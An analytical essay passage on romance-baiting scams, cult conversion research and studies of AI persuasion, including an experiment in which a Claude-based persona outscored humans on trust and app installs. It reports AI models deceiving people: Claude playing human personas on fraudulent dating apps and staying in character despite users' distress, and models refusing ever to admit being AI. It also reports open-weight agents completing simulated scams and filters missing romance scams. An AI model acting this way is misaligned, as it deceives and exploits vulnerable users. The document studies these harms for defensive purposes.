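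A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a Cambodian operation that had automated more of the work. It advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. A man who clicked on the advertisement met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging service Telegram, where he received both automated replies and messages from workers using ChatGPT. After building some trust, the receptionist persona passed him to a "mentor", who pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment. The staff called the last and largest payment "the kill", and blocked him once he had sent as much as he could.

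The division of labour is close to the one Gressel and colleagues found, but a chatbot now does part of the low-level work, and a person still takes the money. The operation had separate lead-generation, reception and supervisory teams. Judging by what its staff typed, it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and fraudsters reporting to their bosses have reasons to inflate their results.

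The Poipet network was no more automated than the case before it. In July 2026 OpenAI again described people using ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and do office paperwork. OpenAI has also said that most of the scams it disrupted used AI within existing methods. The company has an interest in playing down its product's role, but the insiders told Gressel and colleagues much the same thing.

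### The fake dating apps

The clearest exception is the operation behind the 4,700 AI personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, attributes it to an app studio based in China. The studio used Anthropic's model Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user.

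Claude ran these conversations without a person approving each reply. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who were beginning to suspect a bot.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited as gig workers and paid by the message or call. They did what Claude couldn't, mainly making live video calls and following users back on social media, which made the apps seem genuine. Their text was also partly artificial, because they chose from three replies generated by a smaller model from another company. These workers helped the AI pass as human, unlike those in the compounds, who used AI to help them hold conversations.

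Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and lost money by buying coins in the app to refill it. Anthropic does not describe any fake investment or invented emergency, and it gives no figure for losses. This is still romance fraud, because people paid to continue a feigned relationship. But the business looks less like a scam compound than like a companion app passed off as something else.

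The arrangement also removed the need for a handover. A compound saves its best staff for the end because it has to turn a victim's affection into a large deposit. The dating apps charged for the affection itself, in small amounts, so there was no difficult last step for a person to take over.

Claude replied in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. According to the company, the instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and nothing in a conversation showed that users were being charged or deceived. The instruction never to admit to being automated was arguably a clue. In a small number of cases, Claude's written reasoning noted the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but its replies stayed in character. The account is easier to believe because Anthropic was reporting a failure of its own product.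 Anthropic also banned the accounts and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

So by April 2026 at least one operation had automated long stretches of romantic conversation, which none of the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues had reported. It is less certain that the operation had automated trust-building, as Gressel and colleagues use the term. A user who buys more coins to keep chatting has shown some interest in the persona, but may not trust it with much. The studio never asked these users for their savings, so we can't tell how many would have sent them.

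## How people joined the Unification Church, and the dispute over brainwashing

Religious recruitment is more open than romance fraud, so its failures are easier to count. From the 1960s on, sociologists attended Unification Church meetings, interviewed converts and eventually counted how many people joined and how many of them stayed. The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Seoul in 1954. Its members believed he was the messiah, and outsiders called them "Moonies".

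Lofland and Stark published the first of these studies, *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), before the church was famous. They described a small branch on the American West Coast and disguised all the names. A missionary they call Miss Lee had arrived from Korea in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. By mid-1963, after more than a year of observation, there were 21 converts, most of them white, Protestant and under 35. They expected God to restore the Garden of Eden on earth by 1967. Most lived together, put their wages into a common fund and spent their free time looking for more converts.

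### Seven conditions for joining

Lofland and Stark wanted to know why these people had joined when almost everyone else who heard the message had not. They proposed seven conditions, each leaving fewer possible converts than the one before. They thought all seven were necessary for conversion and together were enough.

Future converts had long felt acute tension, usually because life had fallen short of their hopes. One convert, Elmer, thought of himself as an intellectual and an inventor, but he had failed at college twice, worked in a plywood factory and could not speak above a whisper. He was collecting parts for a tiny helicopter that would herd cattle. Lofland and Stark admitted that many people had worse troubles than their converts, so tension alone did little to explain why people joined.

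Converts also looked for religious answers to their problems, where other people might have tried psychiatry or politics. One former soldier never settled on either religion or psychiatry, and moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital. The converts had become religious seekers because no ordinary church had satisfied them. One young man went to Religious Science, a metaphysical church, in the morning and to a fundamentalist church in the evening.

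These three conditions were in place before anyone met the group, while the others depended on timing and on what happened afterwards. Converts came across the group at a turning point. Merwin had bought a house to turn into student lodgings, but the city condemned it and he went bankrupt. Others had just moved, left school or lost a job, so they had fewer obligations and more reason to try something new.

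Next, the newcomer had to form an emotional bond with at least one member, unless they were already friends. Miss Lee's first American convert was a housewife called Bertha, and the others in the original group were Bertha's neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice, Alice's husband Merwin, and Merwin's co-worker Elmer. The bond often came before the belief, and Lofland and Stark describe the last step of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the converts, had already turned his life over to Miss Lee when he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect.

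Ties to people outside the group also had to be weak, or at least out of reach. One newly married student was close to joining, but his wife was uncomfortable at the meetings. One night he rushed in and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing it. A German immigrant who did join avoided such conflict by waiting until his faith was firm to tell his mother, who then disowned him.

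People who met these six conditions became what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts, who sincerely professed the belief but did little about it. To become total converts, who put their time and money at the group's disposal, they also needed intensive interaction with committed members, daily or even hourly. Miss Lee had five verbal converts for many months, and they became total converts only after she moved into Alice and Merwin's house. The German immigrant's older sister resisted moving into the communal home for about 11 months. Within two months of giving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

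Lofland and Stark's model fits all 15 converts for whom they had full information, but they had built it from those same converts. They describe a few people who nearly joined, like the student, but do not compare them systematically with the converts. So they could not show that converts had been under more tension, or had fewer friends, than people who heard the same message and did not join.

### Testing the model on other groups

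In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow took part in the American branch for a year and a half, and he and Phillips also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper.

In their testimonies, members recalled an average of three problems each from before they joined, but this doesn't confirm that strain led them to convert. Surveys had found that Americans in general had plenty of problems too. Some members also said they had noticed theirs only after they began to chant. One man had thought he was a saint until he learned through chanting "what a rotten person" he was. Conversion may have made people see their earlier lives as miserable, in which case that misery can't explain why they converted.

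Turning points raise the same difficulty. In 72% of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, members mentioned a divorce, a lost job or something similar. But they seldom called these events turning points. They used that term for a moment when their faith deepened, often well after they had joined. For one woman, it was when the movement's leader waved to her at a convention.

Other conditions had less support. Only 22% of the testimonies described a religious outlook or search beforehand. Converts also did not need weak ties outside the movement, since friends or relatives had recruited 82% of them. The movement told members to maintain their outside friendships because those friends might join too.

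Snow and Phillips kept only affective bonds and intensive interaction, and thought that any conversion was very unlikely without them. They doubted the role of tension partly because they had no comparison group, but this also weakens their evidence for bonds. We know that 82% of converts joined through someone they knew, but not how many people had a friend in the movement and never joined. The testimonies may also be biased, because the newspaper printed them partly to attract recruits.

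Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including these two, and reached the same conclusion. Bonds mattered in eight of the ten. The exceptions were the Mormons and a UFO group that discouraged close friendships. Greil and Rudy write that intensive interaction was important in all ten, but their table records no evidence of it for the Mormons. Members of the UFO group did not interact much either, and that case is counted because the group demanded extreme commitment. A fairer total for intensive interaction would be eight clear cases, the same eight in which bonds mattered.

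They still called both conditions necessary, arguing that people who joined the Mormons or the UFO group had not really changed their outlook. That may be true, but a rule is hard to refute if its supporters can say that each exception was not a real conversion.

More usefully, they found that the other conditions, religious seeking and weak outside ties, were associated with groups that the public looked down on and that expected members to give up their jobs, studies or families, such as the Unification Church and Hare Krishna. More respectable groups could recruit through their members' friends and had no reason to cut members off from them. This explains why the original model fit the group it was based on but not Nichiren Shoshu.

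Intensive interaction is also hard to separate from joining, because spending a lot of time with members is part of what joining a group means. Better evidence comes from people who went to the same event and made different choices. Greil and Rudy cite the American researcher Marc Galanter, who studied Unification Church workshops. Attendees who joined had a stronger need for companionship and fewer ties elsewhere than those who did not.

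### Counting who joined

The British sociologist Eileen Barker followed a much larger group, more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. As she recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), it took about two years to agree on the terms of her research, which included independent funding and a membership list from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

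Of every 1,000 of these people, about 900 had no further involvement with the church. About 80 joined for more than a week, and the other 20 or so presumably joined for a week or less. Fewer than 40 of the 1,000 were still members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

This high turnover also helps explain why the church looked bigger than it was. When Barker said on the radio that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners contacted the station. One, who chaired an organisation that opposed groups like the church, said he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. He and Barker could both have been right, if most of those hundreds had left.

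Critics of the church thought Barker had drawn the wrong conclusion. They argued that nearly 4% was a remarkable result for one overnight programme, since those people had made a full-time commitment. At the evangelist Billy Graham's mass rallies, only about 1% of the audience came forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. The critics added that no responsible person had ever said mind control worked on everyone, so its failure with most people did not show that the church wasn't using it.

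Both readings fit the figures. A technique that fails with 900 people out of 1,000 can't override the will of everyone who attends. Barker had good reason to stress this, because anxious parents were hearing the opposite from "deprogrammers", who charged up to tens of thousands of pounds or dollars to kidnap adult converts and hold them until they gave up the group. But a technique that most people easily resist can still have a large effect on a few. To measure that effect, we would need to know how many of the same 1,000 people would have given up their careers for a religion without the workshop. The number is probably far below 40, but nobody randomly assigned people to workshops to find out.

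The comparison with Billy Graham doesn't help much, because the people at his rallies and the people at Barker's workshops had selected themselves in different ways. Going to a rally takes an evening, and many of the people there were already Christians who had no need to come forward. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists 1,621 workshop applicants, all of whom had presumably talked to a member and liked what they heard, unlike the many people who walked past. The success rate would be far lower if it included everyone who passed by in the street, just as a scam compound's would be if it included everyone who was sent an opening message.

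The nearly 4% who were still members after two years had presumably spent much of that time among other members, which is the intensive interaction that Lofland and Stark described. The figure therefore reflects up to two years of influence on people who were interested to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much the first weekend contributed.

### Love bombing and the Boonville camp

Barker's figures come from London, and the church's recruiters in California had a reputation for being more effective. Some English members thought the American members were fanatics.

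The early group that Lofland and Stark watched relied on a fairly simple deception. Members went to other religious gatherings and pretended to be seekers. At one retreat, a young housewife saw a member named Lester and felt an overwhelming love for him, though they had never spoken. She sought him out, and he took her to the beach, where he told her that the messiah was on earth. This worked on her, but it depended on finding someone who was already looking for a religion and was drawn to Lester.

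By the 1970s, members in the San Francisco area were inviting young people to dinner and then to a camp near Boonville, north of the city. An account in The New York Review of Books describes a recruit who found warmth and acceptance there and agreed to one longer stay after another. Nobody had told him which church ran the camp. Lofland, who wrote about the church again in 1978, described days so full of lectures, songs and group activities that newcomers had little sleep or time alone.

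Members at the camp also used love bombing. The Parliament of Victoria's *Recruitment methods and impacts of cults and organised fringe groups*, a guidance note for a recent Australian inquiry, lists it as a known recruitment tactic meant to create emotional bonds.

The camp supplied several of the Lofland-Stark model's conditions at once. Love bombing sped up the affective bond, the timetable provided the intensive interaction, and the journey out of the city separated newcomers from anyone who might have talked them out of joining. Recruiters no longer had to wait for a lonely person, because they could keep almost anyone away from outside friends for a few days.

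This may have widened the range of people who joined. Snow and Phillips report that by 1978 Lofland had noticed converts with no earlier interest in religion, and had begun to doubt that seeking mattered as much as he had thought. But young Americans had also changed a good deal since 1963, so the camp may not be the only cause.

The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer treated love bombing as a technique of coercion. The sociologist Thomas Robbins replied that members might sincerely believe they were passing on divine love. He also noted that former members praised the same kind of warmth at the centres where they stayed after deprogramming, and reasonably asked whether that was love bombing too. Hiding the church's name from newcomers is easier to condemn than love bombing, because they could not sensibly decide whether to stay without knowing who was asking them.

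### The dispute over brainwashing

The deaths at Jonestown in November 1978 made the public much more willing to believe in brainwashing. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes a survey two months later that asked people in Washington about a list of religious groups, including one the pollsters had invented. One person in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and more than a quarter disliked it. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book about the Unification Church, mentions a libel case the church lost over a *Daily Mail* story, which claimed that the church had taken a man's son and "raped his mind". The church had to pay costs of £750,000.

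The theory behind such claims came from research on Communist China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed Westerners and Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", a programme of confession, criticism and political study. Many of the Westerners had gone through it in prison. In a 1961 book, Lifton described eight features of a thought-reform environment. The group controls what its members hear and say, and stages events so that they seem spontaneous or ordained. It demands purity, has people confess, and treats its doctrine as beyond question. It replaces argument with stock phrases, teaches members to distrust their own experience when it conflicts with the doctrine, and claims the right to decide whose lives have value.

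Singer applied similar ideas to the new religions. She wrote that their pressures and practices narrowed members' attention, limited their relationships and made them value reasoning less, whether or not the groups intended it. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, later grouped the methods in his BITE model as control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group might control behaviour by deciding where members sleep, and information by keeping critical newspapers from them. It might control thought by teaching them to chant when they have doubts, and emotion by making them afraid to leave. These lists are a good guide to what to look for in a group, but finding the features doesn't show how strongly they affect anyone.

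Sociologists mostly rejected the brainwashing theory. Barker complained that its supporters rarely studied current members and relied on former ones, especially those who had gone through deprogramming. Former members who had left on their own were considerably less critical of their groups. In 1986, Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague published an American survey of 426 former members. About 70% of them had gone through deprogramming, and 44% came from the Unification Church alone. Many of the parents most worried about cults in general had probably learned about them from the Boonville camp.

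Robbins often wrote with the psychologist Dick Anthony, and both thought that the argument relied heavily on the word "brainwashing" itself. People use the word for influence they dislike, and it makes repetitive prayer look like hypnosis and strong faith look like an illness. Robbins also objected to calling group pressure "coercion" when members were free to leave. This is much the same as the distinction between manipulation and coercion, and it matters because the legal case for seizing an adult convert depended on showing that the person had not joined freely.

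Each side also tended to trust its own witnesses. Critics of the church believed former members and attributed current members' happiness to mind control. Some defenders believed current members and dismissed former members as people with a reason to blame the church for their own decisions. Robbins thought both habits settled the question in advance. Another problem was that some of the sociologists accepted invitations to conferences the Unification Church paid for. Opponents called Barker a cult apologist, although her research on the church had independent funding and she testified in court both for and against such groups.

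Singer had meanwhile chaired a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion for the American Psychological Association. In 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility declined to accept the task force's report, which it thought lacked scientific rigour and even-handedness. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so its decision was not a ruling that Singer was wrong about the groups.

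The theory did worse in a federal court in California in 1990. Steven Fishman, a former Scientologist charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity and blamed the Church of Scientology's influence. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe were ready to testify about thought reform, and Anthony advised the prosecution. The judge excluded Singer's and Ofshe's testimony on that subject because scientists did not generally accept the theory as applied to religious groups. The ruling made the theory much harder to use in American courts. But the general acceptance test only determines which experts a jury may hear, so a theory can fail it and still be partly right.

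Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of mind control. Barker's critics defined it by the conditions a group sets up, regardless of how many people give in. One student who went through the church's training at Barrytown, in New York State, concluded that it was a form of thought reform even though it hadn't worked on that student. This fits the distinction between process harm and outcome harm, since the student was describing a process and Barker was counting outcomes. But if a low success rate can't count against the theory, its supporters need some other way to show that the conditions have the effect they claim.

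### Why people stayed

Barker's figures contradict the claim that recruiters can make almost anyone join. The claim that a group can make it hard for members to leave is more plausible. Some supporters of the mind-control theory now make this distinction, and say that recruitment only gives a group the opportunity to start controlling someone.

Barker found that most people who joined left on their own within two years, so whatever held members in the church was weaker than many parents feared. This departure rate does little to explain why some members stayed for a decade, but the way they lived suggests some ordinary reasons they might have stayed.

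Members of the early Californian group usually lived in its housing, gave it their wages and spent nearly all their free time on its work. Leaving meant losing their home, their income and most of their friends on the same day. One person who left the Unification Church after ten years took temporary typing jobs in Calgary, because typing was the only job skill they had left. Ordinary life seemed shallow after years of preparing for the end of the world. A member facing those losses could think clearly and still decide to stay.

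Members also had few people to talk to about their doubts. Minnie Mae recalled that when one convert's faith wavered, the others helped that person through an "attack of Satan". When Barker lived among British members, some of them discussed things with her that they could hardly discuss with anyone else, because they thought of outsiders as satanic and another member might have felt obliged to report them to the leaders. Keeping someone away from sympathetic outsiders can preserve a belief without any special technique for changing minds.

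Barker found that converts whose parents had them kidnapped often returned to the church more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Most of them would probably have left on their own if their families had waited.

Recent work on high-control groups focuses more on these practical restrictions. Lalich's list *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (2025) includes excessive demands on members' time, pressure to live or socialise only with other members, and fear of reprisals for leaving. Lalich warns against using the list to diagnose a cult, because groups range from fairly benign to dangerous.

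The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026) took a similar approach. Its report, published in July, made 39 recommendations for laws and services that address a group's behaviour rather than its beliefs. The committee's anonymous questionnaire received 317 responses. According to the Parliament's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025), 38% of respondents had joined their group through a friend or relative. That is less than half the share in Nichiren Shoshu, but the two samples are too different for the gap to mean much. In the Parliament's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, 85.8% of respondents reported personal restrictions and 94.9% reported psychological harm. People who had been unhappy in a group were surely more likely to answer, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how common such harm is among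 members in general.

The old dispute has continued over this report. Hassan (2026), in *Inside Australia's Landmark Cult Inquiry Report*, welcomed it and interviewed two campaigners who felt that someone in power had finally listened. Doherty (2026), in *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle*, called its conclusions biased and unsubstantiated. The two would probably disagree about brainwashing as well, but a court can determine whether a group took a member's wages or cut off the member's contact with family without settling that question.

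## A week of texting with an AI: trust, compliance and cost

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment alongside their interviews with scam insiders. This let them decide who talked to whom, which researchers can't do in a scam compound or at a church workshop. Volunteers texted two strangers for a week without knowing that one was an AI, and the researchers then compared how much the volunteers trusted each.

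### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited people from the first author's university in India and its wider networks. After a small pilot, 32 people enrolled. Ten withdrew for lack of time or interest. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had a degree.

Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. The researchers asked them to text each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, with no calls, voice notes or video. Over the week, that minimum came to an hour and three-quarters per partner, less than Judy, one of Whitty's interviewees, spent chatting with her fraudster in a single night. Participants often texted for longer than the minimum.

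Both partners followed a general plan that the researchers had taken from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. It was mostly daily attention and emotional support. Each partner posed as someone of the opposite sex to the participant, but the conversations had to stay platonic, so the study tested friendship more than courtship. The AI ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, inside software that made it text like a person. An ethics board approved the deception, staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

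On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The request stood in for the moment when a fraudster gets a victim onto a fake investment platform.

### Trust after seven days

Participants then answered questions about each partner from three standard scales. One measures emotional trust and reliableness, another measures trust in people met online, and the third measures how connected someone felt during a conversation. The researchers averaged the three scores into an overall trust score. They compared the partners with paired t-tests, which use the difference between each person's two scores. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if people trusted both partners equally.

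The AI scored higher on every measure. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for emotional trust (p = 0.004), the overall score (p = 0.007) and connection (p = 0.020), but not for reliableness (p = 0.076) or online trust (p = 0.085).

Running five tests raises the chance of at least one false positive. A strict correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.01, which emotional trust and the overall score still meet but connection does not. The overall score includes emotional trust, so those two results are not independent. Even so, the evidence that people trusted the AI more is fairly good for a study this small.

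Participants' comments also suggest that the AI's strength was emotional. One called it a very good listener who "made me feel heard and understood". Another said talking to it was "almost addictive", similar to how Judy described her fraudster.

Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, or roughly two to four times as many as they sent to the human. They may have written more to the AI because they liked it, or they may have come to like it because it was always available. The AI could answer late at night, while the human partners were texting as part of their jobs, so some of its advantage may have come from its availability rather than from what it wrote. The distinction wouldn't matter to a fraudster, but it matters for any claim that AI is more persuasive message for message.

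Some participants wondered whether the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked if their texting partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that the partner was an AI, that participant said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The AI also made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but people readily accepted its apology for being forgetful.

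When the researchers disclosed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. That is probably part of the explanation, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed some real difference. Knowing that one of the two was an AI also made the question easier, because they could compare the partners. A person on a dating site has no particular reason to make that comparison.

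### Ten people against four

The result that attracted the most attention was that 46% of participants installed the app the AI recommended, while 18% installed the one the human recommended. With 22 participants, the nearest whole numbers are 10 and 4 people. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate "significantly higher", but they don't give a test or p-value with that claim, although they do for the trust scores.

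McNemar's test is suitable when the same people face both conditions. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, doesn't show which partner was more persuasive, so the test counts only people who installed exactly one. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be equally likely to have installed either app. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

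The percentages alone don't reveal how many people installed both apps. It could be anywhere from none to four, since only four people installed the human's app at all. The p-value depends heavily on that number:

| Installed both apps | Installed only the AI's app | Installed only the human's app | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
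| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the last row, for example, six people installed just one app, and all six chose the AI's. The chance that six fair coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is the only row where the probability is below 0.05.

If each person's two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both apps, giving a p-value of roughly 0.11. But someone who agrees to one such request is probably more likely to agree to another, so it's quite possible that three or four people installed both. The difference may be statistically significant, but the published percentages aren't enough to justify the word "significantly". The researchers could settle this by publishing the number of people who installed both apps.

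The AI did better than the human in every row of the table, and people also trusted it more. But with so few participants, the size of its lead is very uncertain, and a p-value above 0.05 would not show that the AI was no better than the human.

A more basic problem, which no test can fix, is that the two partners recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app and the AI suggested a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The participants were mostly graduates, who might have preferred the productivity app whoever recommended it. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have let the researchers separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the app.

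The 46% is also a poor estimate of how many strangers would comply. It leaves out the ten people who withdrew. If all ten would have refused, the rates among everyone who enrolled fall to 31% for the AI and about 13% for the human. More importantly, the researchers had told participants to chat every day, while most real targets ignore the first message. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

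### University staff, not fraudsters

The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training over two days, plus some feedback from the pilot. Press reports have sometimes made them sound like criminals. Park (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Now Better Than Humans at Romance Scams*, describes a comparison between an AI and "a human scammer", though the article later mentions a trained human. The headline of Gaetano's *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (2026) gives a similar impression, and its summary calls the harmless app "sketchy".

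Real fraudsters might well have done better than the study's staff. Gressel and colleagues note that the staff had neither months of practice at manipulation nor the desperation of people doing forced labour, and call their results a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can achieve. But if real fraudsters would have done better, the AI's lead over them would be smaller than the study found.

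On the other hand, compound workers have disadvantages the staff didn't. They may be handling a hundred conversations in a language they don't speak, with a supervisor behind them, so it isn't clear whether they would have beaten the AI. Many of them also paste their chats into ChatGPT and send what it drafts, so a more realistic comparison would be between an AI working alone and a tired person using one.

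The results may also depend on which staff members took part. The t-tests account for chance differences among participants but not among the staff they texted. A few dull or busy staff members could have lowered the human scores substantially.

### Asking a model whether it is human

The experiment depended on the AI denying that it was an AI. To test how consistently models would do this, Gressel and colleagues gave a human persona to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, all available in 2025. They put each of five challenges to each model 20 times. The mildest was a plain question about whether the model was a bot, and another was a complaint that deceiving people this way was unethical.

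None of the 300 replies, 100 from each model, included an admission of being an AI. Each model's true admission rate on those questions was therefore probably below about 3%.

The researchers chose things that an ordinary suspicious person might say, with no technical tricks. Asking was therefore useless for unmasking these models once someone had told them to pass as human. The finding doesn't apply to an assistant without that instruction.

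Developers expect their models to be honest about being AI, but they also train them to follow the system prompt, and here the models followed the system prompt. Staying in character can be legitimate. Someone who chooses to play out a story with a fictional detective already knows the detective is an AI and doesn't want constant reminders. But one of the researchers' challenges came from a person who said they were uncomfortable talking to an AI pretending to be human, which is hard to mistake for role-play.

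Gressel and colleagues reported the problem to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. In April 2026, Claude was still staying in character on the fake dating apps.

### Why filters miss friendly messages

Companies can also run a content filter, a separate program that checks messages and flags harmful ones. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters. The researchers could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they used a model to write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building. Three romance-baiting experts read 40% of them to check that they were realistic. For comparison, the researchers also generated 250 each of tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

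| Type of conversation | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the flagged messages behind the 18.8% and found that every flag was a mistake. For instance, OpenAI's filter had classified a teasing compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The few romance-baiting flags from the other two filters were also mistakes.

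OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, and they missed the tax and shopping scams too, so their failure shows little about romance-baiting in particular. Llama Guard is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams but flagged none of the romance-baiting.

In a tax scam, the messages themselves contain the threats and the demand for payment. In the first week of a romance-baiting scam, the scammer asks how the target slept and remembers that her sister has an exam, just as a real boyfriend would. These messages are fraudulent only because of who sends them and what that person plans to ask for later, and the filter can't detect either. The request for money may come weeks afterwards, from a different person on a different app. Making the filter better at judging single messages would therefore not help much.

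Gressel and colleagues suggest monitoring whole conversations for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This is more promising, but real couples also grow close quickly and discuss money. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the frauds but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 999 innocent ones, so more than nine flags in ten would be wrong. A dating site could reasonably send a warning based on such a flag, but it would be hard to justify closing someone's account.

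They also suggest that users ask a suspicious partner to do a task that people do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting. Models have been improving quickly, so any one task probably won't work for long.

### What an automated scam costs

The insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) concluded the opposite in *Cheap Date?*. They built a simulated online world in which AI agents tried to run romance scams. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions, such as sending messages and emails, without a person approving each one.

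EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes a simulation that linked a dating site, a social network and an email service. The researchers gave 19 models ten attempts each. An attempt counted as a success if the agent emailed the target to ask for a bank transfer and included payment details. This happened in 21 of the 190 attempts, or 11%.

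All the successes came from open-source models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. At least three models must have succeeded, since none had more than ten attempts. Very small models could not run the scam on their own, and the safety features of frontier models, the most advanced ones, held up. Moderately sized open-source models were capable enough to run the scam and complied.

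A successful attempt cost about $0.20 on average, and Francis and colleagues estimate that using such models instead of human labour makes a scam more than 90% cheaper. If that estimate is based on the $0.20 figure, a person doing the same work would cost more than $2.

This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs. EconoTimes also reports an average cost of about $0.30 per run. If that covers all 190 runs, the total was $57, or about $2.70 for each of the 21 successes, more than the $2. A fraudster would soon stop using the models that failed, so the real cost should be much closer to the lower figure, but the 90% saving still depends on finding a model that works.

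It also counts only the cost of the conversation. Gressel and colleagues heard from insiders that a profile set up with a purchased identity often costs $70 to $100. Suppose a $70 profile lasts for 100 conversations before the dating site bans it, adding $0.70 to each. A conversation would then cost $2.70 with a human worker and $0.90 with AI, so AI would save two-thirds instead of 90%. If the site banned the profile after ten conversations, the saving would fall to 20%. Dating sites can therefore keep fraud fairly expensive by banning profiles quickly, even when the conversations cost almost nothing.

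The researchers also programmed the simulated targets to comply, which made them unusually easy to scam. This tested whether an agent could get through every step, but not whether a real person would have paid. Compliant targets also make for short conversations, whereas Jean Booth and "Donnie" exchanged more than 10,000 messages. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of AI-run scams on online marketplaces, points out that every conversation an AI scammer holds still costs money. The $0.20 figure therefore doesn't reflect the cost of defrauding someone like Booth, though AI may remain much cheaper than human workers, who also take longer with reluctant targets.

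The insiders may still have been right about their own situation. In their interviews, in late 2024 and 2025, they were talking about paying for access to commercial models, whereas the cheap runs in the later study used open-source ones. Labour in the compounds is also unusually cheap because much of it is forced.

Cheap conversation could also make scams harder to recognise. Francis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that obvious scam messages save fraudsters time by putting sceptics off at the start. Fraudsters need such messages less once answering a sceptic costs only a few cents.

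### Why the two studies disagree about safeguards

Gressel and colleagues found that leading models would readily pose as human, while Francis and colleagues found that frontier models' safety features were robust. Both findings can be true because the models had different things to refuse. The disclosure test only required a model to keep up a persona, whereas the simulated scam ended with a request for a bank transfer from someone the agent had deceived. A model can recognise that request as fraud much more easily than it can recognise a friendly chat as the start of a scam.

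The frontier models of late 2026 may also be better at refusing than those of 2025. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given how Claude behaved on the fake dating apps. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require giving the same models both tasks.

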